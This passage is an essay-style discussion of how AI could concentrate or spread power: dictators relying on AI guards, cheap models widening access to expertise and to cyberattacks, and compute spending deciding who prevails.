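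Distrust of AI may also restrain would-be rulers, because seizing power with AI systems is risky if they don't reliably do what their owners want. Like Hume's Roman emperor, a ruler with AI guards would need to be able to rely on them. This limit would weaken as developers learn to make AI dependable. Research that makes the systems safer for everyone would also make them more useful to a dictator, unless several independent groups could inspect and control them.

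AI can give individuals abilities that only large organisations used to have. Someone who can't afford a lawyer or an accountant can get much of the same advice from a cheap model. Such models can also help people do harm. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test, an open-weight model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Dangers like this give governments a reason to restrict the most capable systems to a few trusted users, which would concentrate power again.

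Equal access to a model doesn't give people equal power either. A tenant and a large landlord might consult the same AI about a lease, but only the landlord can pay for a thousand copies to study every tenant, court and local election. If AI becomes the main way to get things done, each side's chance of prevailing will depend more on how much computing power it can afford than on which model it uses.
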